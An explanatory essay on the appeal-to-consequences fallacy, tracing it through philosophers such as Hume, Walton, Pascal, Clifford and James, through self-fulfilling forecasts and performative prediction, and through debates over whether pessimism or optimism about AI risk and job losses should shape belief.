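# Appeal to consequences: judging beliefs by how welcome their implications are

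## What the argument is and when it is a fallacy

An appeal to consequences is an argument that a claim is true or false because it would have good or bad effects if it were true or if people believed it. Logic textbooks often call it by its Latin name, *argumentum ad consequentiam*, and class it as an informal fallacy, which is an error in an argument's content or use rather than its formal structure. The reference site Fallacy Files uses Santa Claus as an example. A child who believes in him may be happier and better behaved, but that has no bearing on whether he exists.

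Many arguments that cite consequences are sound. A practical argument from consequences concludes that someone should or should not do something because of its likely effects, such as leaving home early to miss the traffic. People could hardly plan anything without such arguments. They are easy to confuse with the fallacy because both start from a good or bad effect, but the fallacy draws a conclusion about a fact rather than an action.

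A remark about AI shows how close the two can be. In January 2026, Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, ended a conversation about AI, robots and space at Davos by urging the audience to be optimistic. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Musk said that for quality of life it is better to "err on the side of being an optimist and wrong" than to be a pessimist and right. A listener could apply this to any of four questions: whether AI will turn out well, whether to believe that it will, whether to tell other people so, and what to do about AI in the meantime.

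Musk's remark is about what to believe. It gives no evidence that AI will turn out well, and Musk acknowledged that the optimist might be wrong. Earlier in the same conversation he had said that "we need to be very careful with AI", a view about what to do that an optimist can hold. So Musk did not commit the fallacy. A listener would commit it by concluding that AI will probably go well because optimists have nicer lives.

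The gloomiest claims in this debate concern existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The probability a person assigns to such a catastrophe is informally called their p(doom). It is an estimate of what will happen, so finding 20 percent depressing is no reason to lower the estimate to 10 percent.

### Aristotle, Rescher and Walton

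The oldest surviving treatment of arguments from consequences is favorable. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* includes consequences among its "topics", the reusable patterns from which a speaker can build an argument. In *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences* (2009), the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton quotes Aristotle's example, in which education brings both envy, which is bad, and wisdom, which is good. One speaker can therefore argue against getting an education and another can argue for it. Both are arguing about what to do, and both are using the same legitimate pattern.

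A later chapter of the *Rhetoric* lists an argument "from consequence" among the spurious ones, but its mistake has nothing to do with how welcome the conclusion is. In its example, lofty people keep to themselves and Paris lived alone on Mount Ida, so Paris must have had a lofty soul. The argument draws a bad inference from a sign, in this case living alone.

The fallacy in its modern sense appears in Nicholas Rescher's textbook *Introduction to Logic* (1964), from which Walton takes his main example. A speaker asserts that the United States had justice on its side in the Mexican War, then adds that questioning this is unpatriotic and would comfort the nation's enemies by encouraging defeatism. Rescher objected that the second statement is irrelevant to the first. Walton agrees, but thinks it takes some work to show why.

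He begins with the sound version of the argument, which has one premise and a conclusion:

- Premise: bringing about A would plausibly have bad consequences.
- Conclusion: one should not bring about A.

This scheme has three critical questions: how likely the bad consequences are, what evidence supports the prediction, and whether there are good consequences to weigh against them. The argument creates a presumption against A, which comes into doubt if someone asks one of these questions and the argument's defender cannot answer it. A doctor who tells a patient to eat less salt because salt raises blood pressure can usually answer all three. Aristotle's two speakers disagree about the third question, whether good consequences count against the bad ones.

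In this scheme A is something that a person can do. The justice of a war that ended in 1848 is not. Nobody can now bring it about, so the scheme gets no grip on it. (Some beliefs do help to make themselves true, and there the matter is less simple.)

Walton diagnoses the Mexican War argument at two levels. At the level of inference, even if questioning the war is unpatriotic and comforts the enemy, these premises don't support the conclusion that the United States was in the right. To judge that, one would need to know who started the fighting and what territory each side claimed. The premises do give some support to the conclusion that you should not question the justice of the war in public. The two conclusions are worded similarly enough that a listener can mistake a reason not to question the war publicly for a reason to believe it was just.

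Laid out like that, the argument would hardly fool anyone, so Walton adds a second level, the kind of conversation people think they are having. In a history class, the students are trying to settle a difference of opinion, and whoever asserts something has to prove it. In a wartime cabinet, the ministers are deliberating about what to do, and the effect of a public statement on morale is plainly relevant. Rescher's speaker makes a historical claim and so has to prove it, but instead offers a reason not to raise doubts. This shifts the discussion from what is true to what is prudent without anyone's agreement, and the speaker still has to support the claim about the war.

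Judging the argument therefore requires knowing what kind of conversation it came from, and nobody really knows that for a two-sentence textbook example. Walton admits this, and his only evidence that the example comes from a historical dispute is that the speaker opens with an assertion.

Two of Walton's other examples are easier to judge. The first is that a jury should find the defendant guilty because there will be riots if he is acquitted. The prospect of riots is a good reason to move the trial to another town or reschedule it, but it has no bearing on whether he did it. The second, "You should stop drinking unless you want to die young like your father", is purely advice about an action. The argument may be weak, since the father may have died of something else or drunk far more than the son, but Walton carefully distinguishes weak arguments from fallacious ones.

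### Value premises and factual conclusions

Van Eemeren and Garssen (2019), in *And then you are left holding the baby!*, take a stricter view. They work in pragma-dialectics, a tradition that treats fallacies as breaches of the rules for settling a disagreement reasonably. On their account, an appeal to consequences fails because it uses a normative reason (this would be good, or bad) to support a descriptive conclusion (this is so, or is not so). However much someone values the effects of a claim, that is no reason to think the claim is true. No answer to a critical question could repair the argument.

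One of their examples comes from a debate between the biologist Richard Dawkins and Wendy Wright, a conservative Christian campaigner. Wright defended the existence of a loving creator by arguing that people who believe in one are more likely to treat others with respect. Even if she is right about how believers behave, that doesn't show that such a creator exists.

The Amsterdam account and Walton's disagree less than they seem to. Walton uses "argument from consequences" for the whole family, including the doctor's advice, so he has to judge case by case. Van Eemeren and Garssen reserve the Latin name for arguments with a descriptive conclusion, so they can condemn them all. Their rule is simpler, but it fits Rescher's example rather badly, since "the war was just" is at least partly a value judgment. The speaker's values in that example concern the effects of doubting today, while the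 dispute was about conduct in the 1840s. Walton's diagnosis of irrelevance covers this mistake, which the Amsterdam rule misses if read literally.

An obvious objection to both accounts is that the arguer meant only "you should believe it", not "it is true". A reader of Fallacy Files raised this with the site about a passage by the creationist Henry Morris, who had listed seventeen reasons to accept special creation, among them that the belief has a "salutary influence on mankind". The reader pointed out that Morris was recommending a belief, and that nobody gets the benefits of a belief without holding it. The site answered that telling people to believe something ordinarily amounts to telling them that it is true. Morris had also listed the benefits alongside supposed evidence about the age of the earth, without distinguishing the two. This reply seems right about Morris, but it leaves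 open whether the benefits of a belief could ever be a proper reason to hold it, which philosophers dispute.

The same site also argues that even someone who judges beliefs only by their consequences has to find out whether smoking causes lung cancer before judging the belief that it does. That belief frightens smokers, but it also moves some of them to quit. Whether it does more good than harm depends mostly on whether it is true. If smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, the fear does only harm.

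### Unwelcome and false

It is valid to reject a claim because of what follows from it if what follows is false. In a *reductio ad absurdum*, you assume the claim, derive something that cannot be true, and conclude that the claim is false. David Hume contrasted this method with the fallacy in his 1748 *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (reproduced by Hume Texts Online). An opinion that leads to absurdities is certainly false, he wrote, but an opinion is not shown to be false "because it is of dangerous consequence". He thought that arguments from danger did not help to discover the truth and only made an opponent odious. He was defending his view of free will against the charge that it undermined religion and morality, and after rejecting this kind of argument, he answered the charge anyway.

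Van Eemeren and Garssen set out the fallacy in two versions, each next to the sound argument that it resembles.

| Argument | Reason | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Practical argument | Doing X has good effects | Do X |
| Fallacy resembling it | X has good effects | X is true |
| Reductio ad absurdum | If X were false, Y would be true, and Y is false | X is true |
| Fallacy resembling it | If X were false, Y would be true, and Y is unwelcome | X is true |

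In the bottom two rows, the inference is valid if the premise is "Y is false" but not if it is "Y is unwelcome". Everyday words such as "absurd" can blur this difference. Someone who rejects evolution because it would make us descendants of apes, "and that is absurd", may mean that genetics has refuted the idea (it has not) or that the idea is horrible. A few pages after his warning, Hume states an objection to his own view, that it must be false because its implications are "absurd and impious". The word "absurd" would refute the view if it were accurate, but "impious" would not, even if it were accurate too.

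Lord Denning, an English judge, gave a notorious example in 1980. The Birmingham Six, convicted of two pub bombings, were suing the police over beatings. Denning reasoned that if the six men won, it would mean that the police had lied and used violence, and that the convictions were wrong. He called this "such an appalling vista" that the suits should go no further. "Appalling" describes how bad that outcome would be rather than how likely it was, although a charitable reader could take him to mean that misconduct on this scale was too unlikely to believe. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 1991.

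### Whether people notice

Ordinary people recognize the fallacy when it is stated plainly. Van Eemeren and Garssen suspected that it persists in real arguments because speakers phrase a claim of fact so that it can also pass for a recommendation. For example, "X cannot be seen as Y" may mean that X is not Y, or that we should not see it as Y. If the listener hears a recommendation, pointing to bad effects seems reasonable.

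To test this, they gave 31 adults with no training in argumentation theory 35 short invented dialogues, five for each of seven types of argument. The volunteers rated the last contribution to each dialogue on a scale from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In one of the open fallacies, a speaker calls it plausible that the sun will never stop functioning, since otherwise life on earth would become impossible. In one of the disguised ones, about whether men are more rational than women, a speaker says that rationality "cannot be seen as" a male property because seeing it that way would give men an advantage in job applications.

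The open fallacies scored 2.10 on average, the disguised ones 3.13, and sound practical arguments 5.58. Direct personal attacks, which the researchers had included partly to hide the purpose of the test, scored 2.9, so the volunteers rated open appeals to consequences even lower than personal attacks.

The gap of about one point between open and disguised fallacies was statistically significant and matched the researchers' prediction, but I would not rely on it heavily.

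The experiment was small, with thirty-one people and five dialogues of each type. The disguised dialogues were also ambiguous by design, so their middling score may partly come from volunteers who read the claim as a recommendation, which would make the argument a fair one. The disguised fallacy still scored below the midpoint of the scale. The experiment did not cover the "absurd" version.

### From "that is false" to "do not say that"

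People who dislike a claim often object to its being said without disputing its truth. Walton touches on this with the film *A Clockwork Orange*, which critics accused of promoting violence. If the accusation is right, it doesn't show that the film is bad art, but it may be a reason to restrict who sees it. Such objections are practical arguments about speech, and they can be good ones.

Some writers use the term more broadly. LessWrong's *Appeal to Consequence*, a 2021 glossary entry on a forum devoted to rationality, applies it to any argument that uses outside effects, rather than truth, as grounds against saying or believing something. Jessica Taylor had used the term this way in a dialogue posted there in July 2019. Her case against such objections does not depend on what they are called.

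In the dialogue, a charity called People Against Drowning Puppies reports that it saved 2,170 puppies in a year for $1.2 million, or $553 each. Carter has talked to former employees and calculates that the true number is 138, or about $8,700 each. Quinn objects that saying this is bad, whether or not it is true, because the charity is good and criticism will cost it donations, so puppies will drown.

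Carter grants that bad effects can be a reason to keep quiet and asks Quinn to show that the effects here would be bad. Quinn's argument depends on the premise that the charity is good, and when asked why it is, Quinn says that the people there are nice and hardworking. But a charity that saved 138 puppies and reported 2,170 may be neither honest nor effective, so Carter's figure is evidence against that premise. When Carter points this out, Quinn replies that saying so is also bad.

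This is the same problem as in the smoking example, but with two people. Whether stating the figure does harm is a question of fact, and nobody can answer it without discussing how well the charity works, which Quinn's objection rules out. If Carter accepts the objection, the belief that the charity is good, on which the objection depends, can't be corrected. If Carter disputes it, Quinn can raise it again at each new step. Taylor adds that someone who shades the truth for good ends should expect others to do the same, and then has little reason to trust the information that made shading it seem wise.

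Taylor proposes that people weigh consequences when they set the norms of a discussion, but not in the individual arguments inside it. A group might decide in advance that other people's sex lives are off limits, because a norm of privacy does good overall. After that, a speaker can cite the norm. Taylor doesn't require anyone to voice every true thing they know. In replies to readers, she compared the rule to those of chess, where removing the opponent's king by hand is not a legal move. Quinn may openly ask to change the subject by saying "I think it is bad to say this, can we talk about that?", but may not count the objection as a point against the figure of 138. One reader answered that the damage may be done by the time a separate conversation takes place. Taylor accepts this drawback because she wants silencing people to be hard.

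Jeff Kaufman replied in *Appeals to Consequences* (2019), the day after the dialogue appeared. He noted that Taylor was using the term more broadly than usual, and thought her example made the case for candor too easy. In his view, criticizing the charity has good consequences, since a culture that checks whether charities work matters far more than one organization's income this year. Quinn is therefore mistaken about the effects of criticism.

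In Kaufman's harder case, Carter is now a researcher whose small study of a new infant vaccine finds more autism in the group that received it. The result may hold up, in which case doctors should abandon the vaccine, or other researchers may find a flaw in the study. Or newspapers may announce that scientists finally admit vaccines cause autism, parents may refuse unrelated vaccines, and children may die of measles. Kaufman advises Carter to tell other researchers and the drug regulator, seek money for a larger study, and avoid the mainstream press for now. More generally, he thinks people should talk freely among friends and colleagues and take more care as the audience grows and shares less of the background. For most people in between, he thinks a public post is fine if it is "sufficiently verbose, boring, or informal".

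Taylor answered that the study is itself some evidence about vaccines, so Carter should revise that belief before using it to predict harm. This is fair, but one small study of one new vaccine should change the estimate only a little, and the headline would lead to the measles deaths Kaufman fears whether or not this vaccine is safe. If Carter's figure is right, Quinn's prediction of harm no longer holds but Kaufman's mostly still does, so the charge of circularity defeats Quinn's objection and is much weaker against Kaufman's. Disputes over public warnings about AI contain both sorts of objection, which can be told apart by asking whether the predicted harm would still occur if the warning were true.

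## Whether the benefits of a belief are reasons to hold it

The reader who defended Henry Morris to Fallacy Files raised the old philosophical question of whether the benefits of a belief can be a reason to hold it. Philosophers distinguish evidential reasons, which bear on whether a claim is true, from pragmatic reasons, which bear on whether believing it would be beneficial. A fossil is an evidential reason to believe in evolution. If a museum hires only people who believe in evolution, the salary is a pragmatic reason to believe in it.

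### Pascal's wager

The best-known argument from pragmatic reasons is Pascal's, from the seventeenth century. He wrote of God's existence in *Pensées* that "Reason can decide nothing here". But everyone has to live either as a believer or as an unbeliever, so Pascal treats the matter as a bet. Whoever bets on God stakes something finite, the pleasures of one earthly life, and may win an infinitely long and happy one. In modern terms, if the probability that God exists is p, the expected gain is p times infinity, which is infinite for any p above zero and so outweighs any finite loss.

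A person who accepts every step of Pascal's wager has no more evidence for God than before. Pascal openly makes what Walton calls the shift from truth to prudence. His imagined opponent concedes the arithmetic but complains of being "so made that I cannot believe". Pascal advises him to behave like a believer, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief follows.

The American philosopher William James objected to Pascal's wager in *The Will to Believe* (1896). He argued that the Mahdi, the redeemer whom many Muslims expect, could write to us with the same offer of infinite happiness, but would persuade only people already half inclined to believe it. The example also exposes a problem with the wager's arithmetic. If two incompatible religions both promise an infinite reward, multiplying the reward by the probability of each religion gives the same infinite result for both.

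### Clifford's shipowner and James's reply

The English mathematician William Clifford thought that nobody had a right to a belief acquired in Pascal's way. His 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief* describes a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old, badly built ship. The owner has doubts, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has survived many voyages, puts his trust in Providence, and becomes sincerely convinced that it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths, and argues that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. His general rule is that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

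One might object that the owner's crime was sending the ship, whatever he believed about it. Clifford agreed that even a confident owner should have ordered an inspection, but he doubted that a man who has made up his mind can inspect anything fairly. He also argued that each unsupported belief makes the believer more credulous and tempts other people to lie to him. His case against believing something for its benefits therefore rests largely on the harm such believing does. A defender of pragmatic reasons could accept all of this and answer that a rule against such believing may have exceptions even if its effects are good.

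James proposed an exception with four conditions. The choice must be live, meaning that both options seem possible to the person choosing. It must be forced, meaning unavoidable. Going out with or without an umbrella is not a forced choice, since one can stay at home. It must be momentous, like a single chance to join an expedition to the North Pole. And evidence must be unable to settle it. When all four hold, James says, our "passional nature", by which he means our hopes and fears, may, and must, decide, because leaving the question open is also a decision and risks missing the truth.

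James bases his argument on the difference between two aims, gaining truth and avoiding error, which Clifford's rule treats as one. Someone who believed nothing would make no mistakes but would also know nothing. James compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. How much error to risk for how much truth depends on what a person cares about, and evidence doesn't settle it.

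The exception is narrower than the essay's title suggests. It doesn't cover the shipowner, whose question an inspection would have answered, and James advises scientists to wait for evidence in nearly every case. The weakest of the four conditions is that the choice must be forced. James compares the religious doubter to a man who never proposes to a woman because he isn't sure she will "prove an angel", and so loses her. But the man could propose without being sure. Clifford himself says we must often act on probabilities too low to justify belief. James, however, measures belief by willingness to act, so for him the man who proposes already believes to some degree, and much of his disagreement with Clifford is about what "belief" means.

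### A patient who would do better to be confident

The modern dispute is between evidentialists, who hold that only evidence can make a belief rational, and pragmatists, who think that benefits can too. *No Exception for Belief* (Rinard 2017) takes the pragmatist side and offers a case that tests both views. A patient has a potentially fatal illness and knows that she is more likely to survive if she believes she will. Suppose, for illustration, that her chance of survival is 50 percent if she is doubtful and 60 percent if she is certain she will recover.

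Rinard thinks it can be rational for a patient to believe she will recover. Rinard's principle, Equal Treatment, is that beliefs are rational by the same standard as actions such as wearing a raincoat or listening to music. If wearing a raincoat is rational when it has the best expected results, then so is holding a belief. This is simpler than a special rule for belief, and it still explains why evidence matters so much, since true beliefs are usually the useful ones. Rinard compares the strict evidentialist to a singer who always sings on key, which is nearly always wise but unwise when a tyrant has threatened to torture anyone who does.

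Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, argues that benefits can make it rational to try to acquire a belief but cannot make the belief itself rational. On his view, the rationality of a belief or an action depends on the reason on which the person bases it, and one can find that reason by asking what would make the person give it up. He imagines an agnostic whom Pascal has persuaded, and who comes to believe in God after years of ritual. A despot then seizes power and starts persecuting believers. Her belief is now a liability, but she goes on believing. If the despot had arrived while she was still trying to acquire the belief, she would have stopped going to mass. So the benefits were the basis for her churchgoing but not for her belief. Kelly admits that this doesn't prove his conclusion and only shifts the burden of argument to the other side.

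Rinard answers by pointing to people who do seem to base beliefs on benefits, such as theists who say they believe because it gives their lives meaning, and the philosopher Roger White, who reports deciding as a small child that there were no monsters under his bed because life would be easier that way. These cases give Rinard's view some support, but people can be wrong about why they believe things, and a child who has never seen a monster also has some evidence that there are none under the bed.

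A different evidentialist argument starts from what a reason is. *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (Hieronymi, 2005) defines a reason as a consideration that bears on a question. Suppose a mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly that the butler committed a murder, and you are a terrible liar. The butler's desire for revenge bears on whether he did it, while the mob's threat bears on whether it would be good to believe he did. Answering the first question amounts to having a belief about the butler. The threat is the wrong kind of reason for that belief because answering the second question leaves you believing only that the belief would be useful.

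In the patient's case the benefit bears on both questions, because confidence raises her chances. Once she is confident, the evidence supports 60 percent, and an evidentialist can accept her believing that. The disagreement is over whether it is rational for her to go further and be certain. Rinard would say it is if the certainty does more good than harm. Kelly would call the certainty irrational but might well approve of her efforts to acquire it, so in practice the two could give her the same advice.

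The evidentialist description is still more useful. Suppose a surgeon offers an operation with a 70 percent survival rate. It is worth having for someone whose chance without it is 60 percent, but a patient who is certain of recovering anyway has no reason to accept it. Rinard can say that the certainty is then harmful and should be rejected under Equal Treatment. That is true, but somebody has to know the 60 percent figure to recognize the harm, which is the point Fallacy Files made about smoking.

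### Why a reward does not produce belief

If someone offers you a large sum to believe that your office lights are on, and you can see that they are off, wanting the money will not make you believe it. But you can turn the lights on, which will give you the belief and win you the money. Kelly, who takes the example from the philosopher Richard Feldman, notes that people act to gain or avoid beliefs all the time. They exercise partly to avoid having to believe that they are overweight, and a worried parent telephones so as to believe that a child has arrived safely.

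Hieronymi's account explains why the money alone doesn't produce the belief: it bears on a question about the belief, not on the question about the lights. Hieronymi notes in *Believing at Will* (2009) that many philosophers think our inability to believe at will is a deep fact about belief and not just a limitation of human psychology. Rinard doubts this. She sees nothing impossible in a machine that instills belief in an afterlife at the press of a button, or in a creature that wills itself into a belief and remembers doing so.

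Even if the inability to believe at will is deep, it doesn't settle whether benefits are reasons. Rinard observes that nobody can join a professional association just by sitting still and trying hard, yet joining one can be rational. People can also still influence what they believe. Kelly describes a person who follows the evidence faithfully at every moment but investigates further only when the evidence so far is unwelcome. Over the years, this person will collect a pleasant set of beliefs without ever believing anything against the evidence. Many people who would never take Pascal's advice probably investigate this way.

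### Facing what is already true

Rationalist writers on LessWrong mostly side with Clifford. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, popularized a short text for moments when the truth may be unpleasant. He named it the Litany of Tarski, after the logician Alfred Tarski, and the reader fills in the claim at issue. The patient would say that if she is going to recover, she wants to believe that she will, and if she is not, she wants to believe that she won't. This is meant to make her imagine both outcomes and notice that an accurate belief would serve her better in each, though it gives her no information about which will happen. Rinard's case roughly contradicts the idea that accuracy would serve her better either way.

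Yudkowsky also quotes the philosopher and psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin, who wrote that what is true is already so and that owning up to it doesn't make it worse. Gendlin added that people can stand what is true because they are already enduring it. This is good advice about a scan result, since reading it doesn't change the size of the tumor. It is less certain as psychology, because a person may endure an illness for months and then find the diagnosis much harder to bear.

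A related habit is decoupling, which means assessing a claim apart from its associations and effects. The term comes from the psychologist Keith Stanovich's work on reasoning. If a doctor tells a man that four in ten patients like his sister die, he may hear it as giving up on her. To decouple, he would first ask whether the figure is right. He could then decide whether to repeat it to her, and its effects matter a great deal to that decision. The habit misleads only when a claim's effects help determine whether it is true.

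### Beliefs that change the facts

James imagined a climber in the Alps who can escape from a ledge only by making a dangerous leap. Confidence steadies his feet, while doubt makes him hesitate and fall. James thought the climber would clearly be wise to believe what he wants to be true. But he added that the movements of the stars and the facts of history are fixed, and that our wishes should not affect what we believe about them.

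The climber's belief is self-fulfilling, because holding it makes it more likely to come true. The sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, illustrated it with a run on a bank. A sound bank has lent out most of its deposits and can't repay everyone at once. When a rumor spreads that it is failing, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and it fails. James had noticed the same pattern in train robberies. A few robbers can loot a whole train because each passenger expects that anyone who resists will be shot before the others join in. If the passengers all expected each other to resist, nobody would try to rob trains. A self-defeating belief makes itself less likely to come true, as when a forecast of heavy traffic leads drivers to take another road.

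Suppose a climber has a 90 percent chance of keeping his footing if he is confident and a 10 percent chance if he doubts himself. Whichever of these chances he expects, he will be right. The evidence shows how his chance depends on his belief, but it doesn't settle which belief to adopt. He may therefore choose by the consequences, which favor expecting 90 percent. An evidentialist has little to object to, because the belief will be accurate once he holds it. Absolute certainty would still overestimate his chance by ten percentage points, and if confidence made no difference to his footing, the optimism would be a mistake.

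It is easy to conclude from this that whenever a belief affects the outcome, one may believe whatever is best. That doesn't follow. Suppose instead that fear of some disaster makes it more likely, according to the rule

risk = 0.2 + 0.3 × believed risk.

| Believed risk | Resulting risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 100% | 50% |

If believing that the risk is r makes the actual risk 0.2 + 0.3r, the belief is accurate only when r = 0.2 + 0.3r, so 0.7r = 0.2 and r is about 29 percent. Believing 10 percent does some good, since it lowers the risk to 23 percent, but the actual risk is then more than twice what the believer thinks. Someone who learns this and believes 23 percent instead raises the risk to 26.9 percent, and further corrections raise it to 28.1 percent and eventually to about 28.6. If despair about AI made a catastrophe more likely in this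 way, cheerfulness would reduce the danger a little, but cheerful people would still underestimate it.

### Forecasts that remain accurate after publication

Public forecasts raise the same problem on a larger scale. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can be accurate even after people react to it.

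The simplest case can be shown on a graph with the published probability on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 100 percent. A forecast is self-consistent where the curve meets the diagonal, because the two probabilities are equal there. The curve can't be below the diagonal at the left edge or above it at the right edge, so a curve without jumps must meet it somewhere. The curve for the risk rule above meets it once, and the climber's curve meets it at both 10 and 90 percent.

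If people's reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose that all drivers avoid a road if the forecast chance of a jam is above 50 percent, and that otherwise they all take it and a jam is certain. No single forecast is then accurate. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, solves this problem by letting the forecaster choose between forecasts at random. A forecaster who announces 50 percent on half the days and 51 percent on the others will see a jam on half of all days, which is very close to the average forecast. The 1954 papers showed only that suitable forecasts exist, whereas Perdomo proves that an algorithm can find them efficiently, even without knowing in advance how people will react.

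He also shows that they can be poor forecasts. A teacher's pupils might all pass if the teacher gives each of them a 100 percent chance, but only half might pass if the teacher gives each of them 50 percent. Both forecasts would be accurate on average, but the 50 percent forecast doesn't identify who will pass, and half the class would fail under it. As with the climber, accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either forecast.

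Machine learning researchers call this subject performative prediction, a term Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Performative Prediction* for predictions that influence the outcomes they aim to predict. Developers usually respond by retraining the model on new data whenever its predictions become inaccurate. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining settles on predictions that match the outcomes they cause, much as the believed risk above climbed from 10 percent and settled near 29 percent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two ways a model's predictions can come true. The model may have learned a pattern in people's behavior, or it may have steered people toward what it predicted.

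### Shiller on forecasts of job losses

The economist and Nobel laureate Robert Shiller made an argument of this kind about AI in a June 2026 New York Times essay. He warned that fear of mass unemployment could help cause it, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling prophesy*. People who expect to lose their jobs spend less, so businesses sell less and hire fewer workers. Shiller believes something similar deepened the Great Depression. Only about 2 percent of American households owned stock in 1929, so the crash itself can't have ruined most families, but uncertainty about future income led people to stop buying.

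The fear is widespread. In a Quinnipiac poll in March 2026, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to leave fewer jobs for people, up from 56 percent a year earlier. Shiller puts much of the blame on the people building AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft had predicted that most white-collar work would be automated within 12 to 18 months. Both later moved their dates back. Shiller asked such leaders to stop promoting these stories.

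His mechanism is plausible, but it wouldn't make these forecasts come true. Amodei and Suleyman predicted that machines would do the work. In a recession caused by fear, people lose their jobs because customers have stopped spending, whether or not machines can replace them. So the harm Shiller describes is a reason for executives to be careful about what they say in public, but it has almost no bearing on how much office work AI will be able to do. He does offer some evidence on that question by showing that earlier alarms about automation ran ahead of the actual job losses. For example, journalists blamed factory machines for the downturn of 1957–58, which later turned out to be an ordinary recession.

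It is harder to say how much harm the talk is doing. Shiller cites record lows in consumer sentiment and reports that fear of AI is making a slow job market worse, but he also says that hiring has slowed for many other reasons. His best evidence that words can affect spending is a recent paper which found that, after one of Franklin Roosevelt's radio addresses in 1935, spending rose more in cities where more people could hear it. But Roosevelt was a president reassuring the public during a depression, and a technology executive's prediction about office work may have a much smaller effect.

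## Rejecting AI doom as demoralizing and AI optimism as complacent

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong announcing a "Death with Dignity" strategy for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group he co-founded. The title was an April Fools' joke, but he sincerely thought humanity would not solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want even when the systems are more capable than people. He considered the chance of survival so low that doubling it would still leave it at about 0 percent.

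People who believe this may stop working, or they may start fooling themselves, and Yudkowsky wanted to prevent both. He imagined someone with a clever scheme for saving the world who hears good arguments that it can't work. This person answers that if the arguments are right, everyone is dead anyway, so they may as well assume the scheme will succeed. There is some practical sense in this, since a plan matters only where it could make a difference, but it is no reason to believe the scheme will work. Yudkowsky added that people rarely stop at one such assumption. Suppose a planner assumes away five independent obstacles, each with a 40 percent chance of being absent. The chance that all five are absent, as the plan requires, is only about 1 percent.

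### Counting progress in log odds

To keep people working, Yudkowsky offered them a goal they could make progress on. They would earn "dignity" by raising humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p), and their base-2 logarithm is a score in bits. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit.

Raising the probability of survival from 1 to 2 percent changes the odds from 1:99 to 2:98, which adds about one bit of log odds. Raising it from 50 to 67 percent changes the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, which also adds one bit, but the probability rises by about 17 percentage points instead of one.

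One objection is that if survival is what matters, the second improvement is about 17 times as valuable, so a score that treats the two as equal will sometimes lead to the wrong choice of project. The score can also rank gambles wrongly. An even chance of a 0.1 percent or a 1 percent probability of survival gives 0.55 percent overall, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5 percent. But the gamble's average log odds equal those of a guaranteed 0.32 percent, so someone who maximized average log odds would turn it down.

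The best defense of the score is that large improvements may depend on small ones made earlier. Starting from 1 percent, seven successive doublings of the odds give these probabilities:

| Bits gained | Probability of survival |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 7 | 56% |

The last step adds 17 points, but nobody can take it without the six before it. Log odds are therefore a reasonable rule of thumb for people who start from a very low probability and expect many chances to improve it a little. Someone choosing between two large projects should compare the probabilities directly.

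### Disputing the framing

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish granted Yudkowsky's estimate for the sake of argument but objected to the slogan. He found it depressing, and pointed out that "dying with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. His alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who knows that defeat is likely works out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and plays so as to benefit if one turns up. Ladish thought his strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differed.

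This is a practical argument, and it gives no reason to think the risk is lower than Yudkowsky believes. Its strength depends on how people react to each slogan. Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was bad for his own motivation, but not that his replacement slogan would suit people in general. Some readers worried that the replacement would encourage recklessness. Nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, whereas a card player can list every card left in the deck. Someone who wrongly thinks only one way is left may do something desperate to bring it about, and ruin other chances of survival.

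Another reader complained that MIRI had announced an extreme probability of doom without explaining why its view had changed. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, took this as a call to hold pessimistic views to higher standards than optimistic ones. He objected that high and low p(doom) are both factual claims about the world and by default deserve the same scrutiny. The reader replied that he wanted the reasoning, not a double standard. Both were right, since it is fair to ask pessimists for their reasons as long as people ask optimists too.

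### Despair as an objection to the belief

Other critics go further than Ladish and object to believing in doom at all. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports comments by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and François Chollet, then at Google. They reacted to messages from an online forum of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. People there described months of grief, and trouble sleeping and eating.

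LeCun wrote that "Pessimists just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate." He avoided the fallacy, because he was complaining about what the belief does to people and also said that a risk shouldn't be dismissed just because it causes fear. But his claim is hard to reconcile with another complaint he made at the same time, that a small number of well-funded radicals had great influence over policymakers. Those radicals had not given up, and it seems the unhappy members of a campaign group hadn't either. Pessimism may paralyze some people and energize others, and LeCun gave no evidence about which is more common.

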